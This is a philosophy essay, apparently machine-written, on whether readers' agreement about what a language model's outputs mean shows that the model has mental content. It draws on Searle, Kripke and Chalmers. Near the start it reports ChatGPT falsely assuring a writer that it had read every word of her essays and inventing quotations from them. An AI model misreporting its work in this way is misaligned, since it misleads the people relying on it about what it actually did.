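# Does Shared Understanding of a Language Model's Outputs Show That It Has Mental Content?

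## The question and the inference behind it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer people as an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and the model produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Every competent reader of English understands this sentence to be about Madrid and Spain, and to be true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, this agreement among readers shows about the model. Perhaps the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain and the sentence expresses that belief, or perhaps only the readers have mental content, such as beliefs.

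The exchange comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) use it to ask the narrower question of whether the string on the screen is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning. They set aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means anything by it. They point out that users already treat outputs as ordinary language. The columnist Ezra Klein wrote that GPT-5 had found him almost a dozen camps for his children, "all of them real", and a name on a list can only be real or made up if it is supposed to refer to something. Developers do the same when they train a model to be honest, since honesty makes no sense for text that could not be true or false.

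Readers also agree on what an output says when it is false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced assurances that it was reading "every word," along with quotations that appeared nowhere in her work. She could catch the fabrication because the meaning of those sentences was plain. An output is *intersubjectively interpretable* when competent readers, working independently, largely agree on what it says, whether or not it is true.

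### How the model produces the sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the standard design, the transformer, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network first maps each token of the user's question to a vector, a long list of numbers. This initial vector is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the ones that matter in context. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it".

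After the last layer the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given everything that came before:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After the question about Spain, most of the probability might fall on "Madrid". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text. If it picked "Madrid", the next token is likely to be "is". The program repeats these steps until the sentence is complete.

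The numerical weights that turn the question into these probabilities come from training. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error in predicting the next token across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about Spain's capital, it might well continue with a question about Portugal's. In posttraining, developers train the base model on prompts paired with good responses, then adjust it further using people's rankings of its outputs, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless answers.

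This account does not mention beliefs or meanings, but it leaves open whether the model has them. The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner call it, is one argument that the model lacks them: because pretraining minimises prediction error, the model only predicts tokens and so cannot have any more sophisticated capacity. They reply that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system ended up doing. A description of natural selection would not mention beliefs either. Equally, nothing in the account shows that the model has beliefs.

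### States that are about something

An *intentional state* is a state that is about something. For example, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). The word "intentional" misleads newcomers because it suggests intending to act. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, explains that an intention is only one kind of intentional state, and that beliefs, fears and hopes are equally good examples. The object of intentionality does not have to exist. Speaks also counts the name "Zeus" as an example, since it purports to be about someone.

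The *content* of an intentional state is what the state represents as being the case. If the state is mental, its content is called *mental content*. Two states can concern the same object but differ in content. For example, a tourist who thinks Barcelona is the capital of Spain could believe that Madrid has a royal palace without believing that the capital of Spain has one, even though "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" refer to the same city.

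A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a content that a whole sentence can express. A schoolchild believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A Madrid innkeeper in 1550, before the royal court settled there, might have wanted it to be. They have different attitudes to the same content, so explaining any such state requires explaining both what makes it a belief rather than a wish and what makes it about Madrid. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why both matter for AI systems. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even an observer who knew which proposition it was would still need to know whether it was one of the system's goals or part of its model of the world.

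Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from dormant ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he would look for active attitudes in the activations, the numbers that arise as the network processes a particular text, and for dormant ones in the weights. So if a language model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it presumably believed this before anyone asked.

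### Original and derived intentionality

A belief about Madrid seems to be about Madrid without anyone having to interpret it. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness *original* intentionality. A road sign that reads "Madrid 40 km" is also about Madrid, but only because a highway authority put it up and drivers know how to read it. Its intentionality is *derived* from the minds that made it or use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the intentionality of signposts, pictures and words as derived.

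A thermometer is harder to classify. The numbers printed on the glass have derived meaning, as the road sign does, but the height of the mercury varies with the temperature as a matter of physical law, whether or not anyone reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes a proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske that any device that carries information in this sense already has some degree of intentionality. But a belief about the temperature can be false, whereas a bare correlation between mercury and heat does not obviously contain anything that would count as a mistake. Chalmers finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. He calls such states *generalized* propositional attitudes, partly because people usually take beliefs to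 require a mind, and whether any AI system has one is highly controversial.

Dennett and Haugeland use a clear example to illustrate how a machine's "meaning" is derived from the purposes of the people around it. An American drinks machine enters a certain internal state whenever someone inserts a quarter. Occasionally a metal slug triggers the same state, which counts as a mistake. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which it cannot tell apart from quarters. The state is now correct when a quarter-balboa triggers it and a mistake when an American quarter does, although the mechanism is the same and only people's purposes have changed.

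Dennett and Haugeland also describe an earlier case much like the Madrid exchange. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only as a tool made for human readers. If its contents were put into a computer with a system that answers typed questions, naive users might suppose that they were communicating with somebody. The natural response is that the machine is still just a tool, and that any aboutness in its answers is a by-product of how humans use it. Dennett and Haugeland call this response persuasive but "not really an argument", and the approach they favour denies that even human mental representations have a special original intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett's reason is that natural selection produced human intentionality. The distinction between original and derived intentionality is therefore standard in this debate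 but also disputed.

### Content and consciousness

Whether the model has a state with the content that Madrid is the capital of Spain is a different question from whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the model. Most philosophers of mind do not expect an answer to the first question to settle the second. Human cases suggest why. A person in dreamless sleep still has beliefs about Paris, though having them doesn't feel like anything at the time. A throbbing pain is certainly felt, but philosophers dispute whether it is about anything.

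Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, however, hold that aboutness has its source in conscious experience, so a system without experience could have at most derived aboutness. On this view, the question about Madrid is partly a question about consciousness. Anyone who doesn't accept it can ask about the model's contents without deciding whether the model has experience.

### Three things that "having semantics" can mean

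Semantics is the study of meaning, and researchers often ask whether language models "have" it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that the phrase covers three different things, which the Madrid exchange helps to pull apart:

- **Producing words with content.** The string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A road sign meets this standard.
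- **Having internal states with content.** Something inside the system, such as a pattern of activation, represents Madrid as the capital of Spain. Words are not needed for this. A mouse with a map-like representation of its surroundings would qualify.
- **Understanding words with content.** The system grasps what the question asks and what the answer says, as a reader does.

Søgaard himself assumes that producing and comprehending text draw on the same capacity, but he assumes nothing about internal states. He also makes a distinction that applies across the list, between inferential and referential semantics. *Inferential* semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, for example that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" implies "Spain has a capital". *Referential* semantics concerns the relation between the word "Madrid" and the city. A system might be good at inferential semantics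 and, some philosophers think, have no referential semantics.

Even the most modest item on the list is controversial. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* argues that meaningful language requires at least implicit intentions, to refer to something or to communicate it, and that language models cannot have such intentions. Stone and Stojnić think that meaning requires much less, and that a chatbot's outputs can be meaningful even if the chatbot has no mental states. On either view, readers will still agree about what the Madrid sentence says, and whether the model has internal states with that content remains a further question.

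### The inference in four steps

People who move from "we all understand what it said" to "it must have something in mind" rarely spell out how they got there. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers agree on what the output says.
2. So it is an objective fact that the output says this.
3. So the content belongs to the system that produced the output, and not only to its readers.
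4. So the system has a state with that content.

Step 1 is an observation about people, which anyone could check by asking readers separately for a paraphrase. Step 2 turns it into a claim about the sentence. This claim depends heavily on the meaning of "objective", a word for which the philosopher John Searle distinguished two senses. Step 3 introduces the machine. Millière and Buckner ask whether readers are instead "merely projecting meaning" onto strings that resemble the sentences people utter. Step 4 moves from content that belongs to the system in some way to a particular state in or of the system, such as a belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain. This may be a small step for an interpretationist, who holds that having beliefs just is being a system whose behaviour is well explained by ascribing them.

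Cappelen and Dever defend a related inference. As Millière and Buckner present it, the argument starts from what the model does and relies less on agreement about what its words mean. People say literally that the model answered the question, and their everyday way of identifying such acts is reliable. Answering makes sense as an act only if whoever answers has beliefs and intentions. So whatever justifies the claim that the model answered also justifies the claim that it has beliefs and intentions.

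### Two readings of "establish"

There are two quite different things someone could mean by claiming that shared understanding *establishes* mental content in a model.

On the *constitutive* reading, for the model to have the content is simply for readers to agree on what its outputs mean. A banknote, for example, is money because people treat it as money, and no laboratory test of the paper could show that they were all mistaken. If mental content worked the same way, readers' agreement on what the model's outputs meant would settle whether it had states with that content, and looking inside the network would be irrelevant.

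On the *evidential* reading, readers' agreement is a sign that the content is there, but whether it is there doesn't depend on what they think. Similarly, several witnesses who independently describe the same red car give a detective reason to believe it was red, though their agreement doesn't make it red. Such evidence can be strong or weak, and it can mislead. Millière and Buckner apply to language models a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. They argue that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, because a model can succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance when the test questions were already in its training data. On the evidential reading, other possible explanations of the Madrid sentence therefore matter a great deal, and what happens inside the network is relevant evidence.

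A single clear case of a system whose outputs everyone understands, but which has no mental content, would refute the reading on which such agreement is enough to constitute content. It would barely weaken the evidential reading, just as one mistaken witness doesn't show that testimony is worthless. Someone might also accept different readings at different steps, holding that agreement among English speakers constitutes the meaning of the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" but is only evidence, weak or strong, about the model that produced it.

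## What agreement among readers makes objective

Readers agree that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Step 2 of the inference is that this meaning is an objective fact. Whether that is right depends on what "objective" means. People apply the word to both claims and things, and a claim can be objective even if the thing it describes is not. Searle's work on this ambiguity shows how far step 2 is correct and why step 3 does not follow from it.

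### Objective claims and objective things

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) calls a judgment epistemically objective if the facts that make it true or false do not depend on anyone's attitudes or feelings. His example is the judgment that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632. The judgment that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens is epistemically subjective, because its truth depends on the attitudes and points of view of the people who make it and hear it. Searle adds that this contrast is a matter of degree.

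In the *ontological* sense, "objective" describes how a thing exists. A mountain is ontologically objective because it exists whether or not anyone perceives it, while a pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only if somebody feels it.

Claims of either kind can concern things of either kind, which gives four combinations:

| | About something ontologically objective | About something ontologically subjective |
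|---|---|---|
| **Epistemically objective claim** | "This mountain is 3,000 metres high." | "The patient has a pain in her lower back." |
| **Epistemically subjective claim** | "This painting is beautiful." | "The pleasure of tasting oysters is finer than the pleasure of tasting chocolate." |

("This painting" here means the paint and canvas, which would still exist in an empty gallery.)

Only the patient can feel her back pain, and a doctor may have no way to confirm it. But if she has the pain, a doctor who thinks she is pretending is wrong. *Searle's concept of ontological subjectivity* (Dowd, 2011) makes the same point about pleasure, which a person either is or isn't feeling, even if other people can't know for certain. So a claim can be epistemically objective even when nobody else can check it, let alone agree with it.

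### Facts that depend on observers

Searle also distinguishes features a thing has anyway from features it has because people treat it in a certain way. His example is an object made partly of wood and partly of metal. It would have the same mass whatever anyone thought of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Being a screwdriver is therefore *observer-relative*, where "observers" includes makers, owners, buyers and users. Having a certain mass is *observer-independent*, or "intrinsic", the word Searle usually uses in 1995.

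As a rough test of whether a feature is observer-independent, Searle asks whether it could exist if there had never been any humans or other sentient beings. The test gives the wrong answer for minds, since a world without sentient beings would contain no pains or beliefs. Searle therefore makes an exception for mental states, which he counts as observer-independent because they exist whether or not anyone treats them as mental states.

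Money shows that an observer-relative fact can still be epistemically objective. A five-dollar bill is money only because people accept it as money. Searle says that for features like this, seeming is logically prior to being. Nothing could be money unless people took some things to be money, whereas Mount Everest had snow on it before anyone thought about it. Yet it isn't a matter of opinion whether the bill in his pocket is money, and a shopper can be mistaken about whether a particular object is money.

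Conversely, a pain is ontologically subjective, since it exists only as felt, but observer-independent, since no onlooker can create or abolish it by deciding how to regard it. Searle's terms obscure this contrast, because he also calls screwdrivers' being screwdrivers "ontologically subjective". Dowd objects that this lumps together two different things. Barack Obama was president in 2011 because people recognised him as president, and he would have stopped being president if everyone had forgotten the institution. People's thoughts created the presidency, but it was not made of those thoughts, nor was it one of anybody's experiences. Dowd proposes dropping the category of the ontologically subjective and speaking separately of what is mental and what is observer-relative.

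Searle returned to these distinctions in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), which the literary scholar Bill Benzon quotes at length in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017). In the essay, Searle says that the computation is observer-independent when he adds 2 and 2 himself, but that a pocket calculator's computation is observer-relative. His claim about the calculator needs separate examination.

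### What this does to the inference

Searle applies the same account to language. People impose functions on objects, and one of those functions is to represent something. His example is the sentence "Snow is white", which people use to represent snow as being white, whether or not it really is. Marks and sounds would not represent anything if nobody used them to.

Step 2 is true in this sense. It is an epistemically objective fact that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and a student who translates it as a remark about Lisbon is wrong. But if Searle is right, this fact is also observer-relative, like the fact that a banknote is money. Step 3 requires more, because it attributes the content to the system that produced the sentence and not only to its readers. If the sentence has its meaning because of how English speakers use its words, the objectivity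 of that fact does not make it a fact about the machine that printed the sentence.

Beliefs seem to be different. Searle's example is his own belief that Bill Clinton is president, which he has even when he isn't thinking about it. He would have it if no one ever ascribed it to him. For a language model to have mental content in this sense, it would need states whose content did not depend on how anyone read its outputs. (Interpretationists would want to qualify this.)

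Whether a language model has mental content depends on whether the content of its states is observer-independent. Calling those states ontologically objective doesn't help to establish this. The electrical charges in a data centre exist whether or not anyone experiences them, but so does gravel, and gravel isn't about anything. Nor would it count against the model if its states were ontologically subjective, because pain is ontologically subjective and still real.

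A property can be independent of observers and still depend on other things. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in quantities that would not harm a person, so its toxicity is relative to a species, but it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about chocolate. Similarly, a state inside a model might get its content from causal connections with the world or with its training text, and have that content whether or not anyone interprets it. It may be hard to tell whether a property depends on observers or on something else. Searle gives the example of colours, which people once took to be intrinsic features of objects and which many now think exist only relative to observers' experiences.

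Agreement among readers reveals observer-independent content in the readers. Searle points out that although being a screwdriver is observer-relative, *thinking* that something is a screwdriver is an intrinsic feature of whoever thinks it. Similarly, if a thousand people take the model's sentence to be about Madrid, each of them has a thought about Madrid, but this doesn't settle whether the model has one.

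### Readings that a community shares

Someone might object that step 2 fails even on its modest reading, because claims about meaning are never objective. Benzon argues this about literature in a 2016 blog post, reposted as *Subjectivity vs. Objectivity in the epistemic and ontological senses (John Searle)* (2018). He reasons that a text's meaning is ontologically subjective because it depends on someone's experiencing the text. Claims about that meaning are therefore observer-relative, "and so those claims are epistemically subjective." Some readings may be "intersubjectively held" among a group of readers, perhaps what Stanley Fish called an interpretive community, but Benzon does not think this makes them objective. He does think that literary form is objective.

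Benzon is right that a shared reading is not automatically objective. If everyone on a beach finds the moon beautiful tonight, their attitudes still determine whether it is, and those attitudes just happen to agree. But his inference from "observer-relative" to "epistemically subjective" is invalid. The fact that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill is observer-relative but epistemically objective. Searle's own list of observer-relative statements includes both the epistemically subjective "The moon is beautiful tonight" and the epistemically objective "That object is a paperweight."

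A text's meaning can be objective even though understanding it is an experience. In *Searle vs Lawson*, Searle responds to a relativist who argues that there is no objective truth because all statements come from some subject's point of view. Searle accepts that conscious subjects make every statement from a point of view, but denies that this makes every statement a matter of opinion. Likewise, each reader's experience of understanding the Madrid sentence is private, but this doesn't make the sentence's meaning in English private.

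Benzon accepts something close to this in the comments under his post. A commenter argues that "That machine is amazing to Bob" is false if the machine doesn't amaze Bob, and Benzon agrees that whether something amazes a particular person is a matter of fact. If so, what a sentence means to English speakers in 2026 is also a matter of fact, which is all step 2 requires.

His conclusion may still be right about much of literature, for a different reason. William Blake wrote of "dark Satanic Mills", and critics disagree about whether he meant factories, churches or something else. Knowing what "mill" means in English doesn't settle what these mills stand for, so readers may have to rely on their own responses. Readers of a chatbot's poem might likewise all agree that it mentions a railway station in Madrid but disagree about whether it is about grief. So even step 1, the observation that readers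 agree, holds more firmly for some aspects of an output than for others.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Another comment under Benzon's post suggests a simpler idea of objectivity, in which an exam is objective if the same answers get the same score no matter who marks them. This is much like being intersubjectively interpretable, and an exam can easily achieve it even if its answer key is wrong. If the key lists Barcelona as the capital of Spain, markers who follow it will all give the same scores, and they will all mark "Madrid" as incorrect.

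Agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic objectivity. Whether Rembrandt had an even or odd number of hairs on his head on a given morning in 1632 is an objective matter, although nobody knows the answer and nobody could give people good grounds to agree on one. People in many places once agreed, wrongly, that the sun went round the earth.

Agreement helps make some claims about constellations true. Orion is a constellation because people picked out that pattern of stars and named it, so anyone who says that Rigel belongs to it is right. But Orion's stars do not form a group in space. Bellatrix, one of the hunter's shoulders, is about 250 light-years from the earth, and Rigel, one of his feet, is more than 800. Stargazers could agree that the stars form such a group as confidently as they agree that Rigel belongs to Orion, and they would still be wrong.

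People can agree because of something they have in common, as when they see faces in clouds. Several people may independently point to the same cloud and describe the same nose and chin. The cloud's outline does look like a face to human beings, but they agree mostly because the human visual system finds faces very readily. Their agreement does not show that the cloud depicts anybody.

Even where practice settles the facts, the members of a group can all agree and be wrong. A forged banknote is a forgery even if every shop in town accepts it. Modern readers of an Elizabethan letter might all take "I will come presently" to mean that the writer would come in a while, when in the English of the time it meant that he would come at once. Their agreement shows how they use the word, but the letter uses it in the older sense.

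For a language model, then, it matters why readers agree. They agree about the Madrid sentence mainly because they all know English. They would agree just as well if a quiz program had stored the sentence as a fixed string and displayed it whenever somebody typed the question. The evidential reading of "establish" can make this more precise. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the system that produced the sentence has a state with that content, and let $A$ be the fact that readers agree on what the sentence says. For someone who already has the sentence in front of them, Bayes' rule gives

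$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\text{not-}C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not-}C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not-}C)}$$

Readers of English will agree about what this sentence means whether or not $C$ is true, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and learning that they agree should barely change anyone's confidence in $C$. A thousand readers add almost nothing to what one competent reader could report. The model's ability to produce an apt sentence, and to do so in reply to many unfamiliar questions, may well be significant. But that evidence comes from the model's behavior, and readers' agreement only confirms what its words mean.

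### Communal practice as the standard of correct use

So far, we have taken the standard for using a word correctly to be whatever English speakers collectively do. Some philosophers make much stronger claims about communal practice, and if they are right, agreement might bear on who has thoughts as well as on what words mean.

The most discussed version comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke sets out Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him and does not endorse it himself. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

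$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so her past answers cannot show which of them she meant.

She might reply that she was following a rule, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. Perhaps she has always meant "quount", which agrees with counting only in the cases she has met. Any rule she cites to interpret this one will also need interpreting. She might instead appeal to her dispositions to answer in certain ways if asked. These are finite too, since some numbers are too long for her to add before she dies, and people are also disposed to make mistakes. Dispositions also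 concern only how she would answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine how she should answer.

The same difficulty arises for a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) argues that treating meaning as use can explain how a model gets things right on text that resembles its training data. But this view does not justify assuming that an expression keeps the same meaning however far new text departs from that data.

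*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) holds that if a sufficiently capable interrogator can identify the function a system computes from its outputs, the interrogator is approximating an observer-independent fact. It claims that people already do this with language models, and presents its account as a competitor to Searle's rather than a refutation. But any finite set of answers fits infinitely many functions, so a real interrogator has to assume that the system is computing one of the simpler ones. That assumption may be sensible, but even if it is correct, knowing the function is not enough to know what the system's states are about, since a machine that adds computes the same function whether the numbers stand for apples or votes.

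Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the speaker makes it true that she means plus. He asks instead when people are justified in *saying* that she means plus, and how saying so is useful to them. Kripke calls this a *sceptical solution*. People are justified if she answers as they would in enough cases. For example, a shopper hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer counts out apples up to five, the shopper is satisfied, and each has grounds for saying that the other means five by "five". A Robinson Crusoe alone from birth would have no such grounds. Whatever seemed right to him would be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that in such a case "we can't talk about 'right'".

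Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein held this view. Malcolm's *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* describes a sharp split between philosophers who think following a rule presupposes a community in agreement and others who call this a caricature. The account also has trouble with the unanimous mistakes described above. If "green" applies to something just when other people are inclined to apply it, an individual can be wrong about what is green, but it is hard to see how everyone could be. The community as a whole then seems to face the same problem as Crusoe.

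If the sceptical argument works, it applies to thoughts as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Paul Boghossian's point that the argument relies only on features of content, not on what kind of thing has the content, so it applies to a belief about 68 + 57 as much as to the symbols. Someone who accepts the communal solution for words therefore has reason to accept it for thoughts. That reason doesn't apply to someone who holds only that convention fixes what English sentences mean, so Stone and Stojnić, for instance, can call a chatbot's outputs meaningful and leave open whether it has thoughts.

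Even if the communal account extends to thoughts, it wouldn't support the inference from readers' agreement, because it relies on a different kind of agreement. Readers of the Madrid sentence agree with *each other* about what it means, as drivers do about a road sign. In the sceptical solution, the speaker agrees with the *community* in how she goes on using her words. A road sign can't do this because it doesn't go on to use any words. A language model is at least a candidate, since it applies "capital" to Lisbon and Paris, as other speakers do, and withholds it from Barcelona.

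Whether this is enough depends on what else belonging to a linguistic community involves. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because, it says, following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does and ask one to justify it. The paper draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding is inseparable from being accountable to others for one's commitments. A defender of the model could reply that users correct chatbots every day, that chatbots then revise their answers, and that developers use people's judgments to adjust the weights. An opponent would answer that adjusting a system is not holding it to account. This dispute is about the model's part in the practice, so more evidence that readers understand its outputs will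 not settle the dispute.

The sceptical solution also offers less than step 4 requires. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the community's shared inclinations are not supposed to form a new fact that constitutes meaning. They only entitle people to talk as if someone means plus. If they also entitle people to say that a model believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, then on this account no state in the model makes that statement true, and no such state makes it true of a human being either.

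## Whether meaning in a machine exists only for its readers

Searle, by contrast, holds that there are facts about what people think but no such facts about a computer itself. His pocket calculator goes through a series of electrical states, but he says that these count as adding 2 and 2 only because a conscious being can interpret them that way. Benzon (2023) quotes this passage from Searle's 2014 essay in *MORE on the issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* to extend it to language models. If the extension works, the Madrid sentence has meaning only for its readers, not for the system that produced it, and step 3 of the inference fails.

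### One circuit, two gates

A small circuit illustrates Searle's point. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, cites the philosopher Ned Block's example of electrical gates that use two voltages, 4 volts and 7 volts. Block says engineers assign 1 and 0 to these voltages only by convention. Suppose such a gate has two inputs and one output, and the output is at 7 volts only when both inputs are.

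| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 volts is read as 1 | If 7 volts is read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

In the third column the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. In the last column the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Nobody has touched the circuit. The two columns are related by one of De Morgan's laws:

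$$A \text{ or } B = \text{not}\,(\text{not-}A \text{ and not-}B)$$

The same thing happens in a simple calculator that stores numbers as four binary digits, so that 2 is 0010 and 4 is 0100. It takes in 0010 twice and produces 0100, or 2 + 2 = 4. If the labels 0 and 1 are swapped, the same electrical event takes in 1101 (13) twice and produces 1011 (11). Under this labelling, the circuit adds its two inputs plus 1, and drops 16 when the total is too big for four digits (13 + 13 + 1 = 27, and 27 − 16 = 11). So Searle is right that the voltages alone do not make the event an addition of 2 and 2.

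But the circuit's behaviour stays the same when the labels change. Suppose the gate controls a bank vault. Each input wire goes to 7 volts when a manager turns her key, and the vault opens when the output wire goes to 7 volts. An engineer who reads 7 volts as 1 will call the circuit an AND gate that opens the vault if both keys are turned. A colleague who reads 7 volts as 0 will call it an OR gate that keeps the vault shut if either key is unturned. They are describing the same behaviour, and one key alone won't open the vault under either labelling.

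The circuit also limits which gates the engineer can get by changing the labels. She can label each of the three wires separately, which gives her $2^3 = 8$ labellings, but none of them produces an "exclusive or" gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. That gate gives one output in two of its four rows and the other output in the remaining two, whereas the vault circuit always has one row that differs from the other three.

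The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed in 2014, made a similar point in a letter to the magazine. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but some substances, such as sand, are never food. He called such facts relational. What the vault circuit computes is relational in the same way, because it depends on both a labelling and the outputs the circuit produces.

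### Could a wall run a word processor?

In 1990, Searle argued that on the textbook definition, an object is a digital computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states in a suitable way. He claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have had the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By that standard the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

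Searle did not say how to find the pattern, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a recipe in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out in order to rebut it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Take one that simply alternates between two states, A and B, and take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, because the radiation that reaches it keeps changing. Call its condition during the first minute $s_1$, its condition during the second minute $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. Then define two new states:

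$$a = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7 \qquad b = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6$$

During these seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for other automata that take no input, however complicated their sequences of states.

Chalmers replies that implementing a program also depends on what the physical system would do in other circumstances. For every rule that leads from a state P to a state Q, being in a state corresponding to P would have to cause the system to go into a state corresponding to Q. The rock fails in two ways. First, if a cold wind had blown at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that is neither a nor b. Second, most automata have rules that a given run never uses. If this one also had a rule leading from C to D, the recipe wouldn't specify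 which condition of the rock counts as C. Putnam has matched only the record of a single run, which Chalmers calls a trace.

A pocket calculator passes the test, since pressing 2 + 3 would have produced 5. A language model passes too. If the user had asked about Portugal, the network would have gone through different states, and its most likely answer would probably have been "Lisbon". A wall fails, even if someone draws up a mapping that matches its molecules to the exchange about Madrid, because nothing she could do to the wall would count as asking it about Portugal.

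Chalmers admits that the test is still too easy. Suppose a rock contained a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever it is set). The clock would make the transitions reliable, and the dial's unused settings would supply states for the unused rules. Such a rock would implement every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to divide into separate components that correspond to the components of the program, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* reports his conclusion that Putnam's proof doesn't extend to automata with this sort of structure, which are also more likely to matter for minds.

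The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more recent test, which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024. A rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Someone who labels these temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1 could claim that the rock is flipping a digit at each step. One problem is that the sun causes the warming, and in the evening the rock would cool. Anderson and Piccinini add that the rock's temperature carries more information than the digit. Anyone who knows that the rock is at T+2 knows it is at the second 0 in the series, but someone who knows only that the digit is 0 can't tell which 0 it is. They require each physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the digit it stands for.

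In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) rejects the appeal to what would have happened. He argues that over a limited period every open physical system still goes through the same sequence of states as any given program running on a given input, and concludes that feelings and visual experiences can never be explained functionally. Knowledge does seem to depend on events that never took place, though it may well seem odd that a person's pain should. If a pupil would have written "Madrid" in answer to every question in a geography test, her teacher has good reason to doubt that she knows the capital of Spain.

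Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation, with more emphasis on causal relations, could rule out the wall, but he didn't think this would help. John Preston notes that Searle considered the point about observers more fundamental than the point about the wall. On Searle's view, scientists might discover a pattern in someone's brain that matches a word processor, but the pattern would become a computation only when someone interpreted it as one, just as a piece of wood and metal is a screwdriver only because people treat it as one.

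After this concession, much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "computation". Piccinini holds that computation doesn't require representation. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?* he recommends an account on which only special sorts of systems compute in the sense that digital computers do. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, thinks that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, and that hurricanes don't compute because they lack them. Whether or not the vault circuit computes, it has a causal structure that doesn't depend on observers, and someone who is wrong about this structure will be wrong about when the vault opens.

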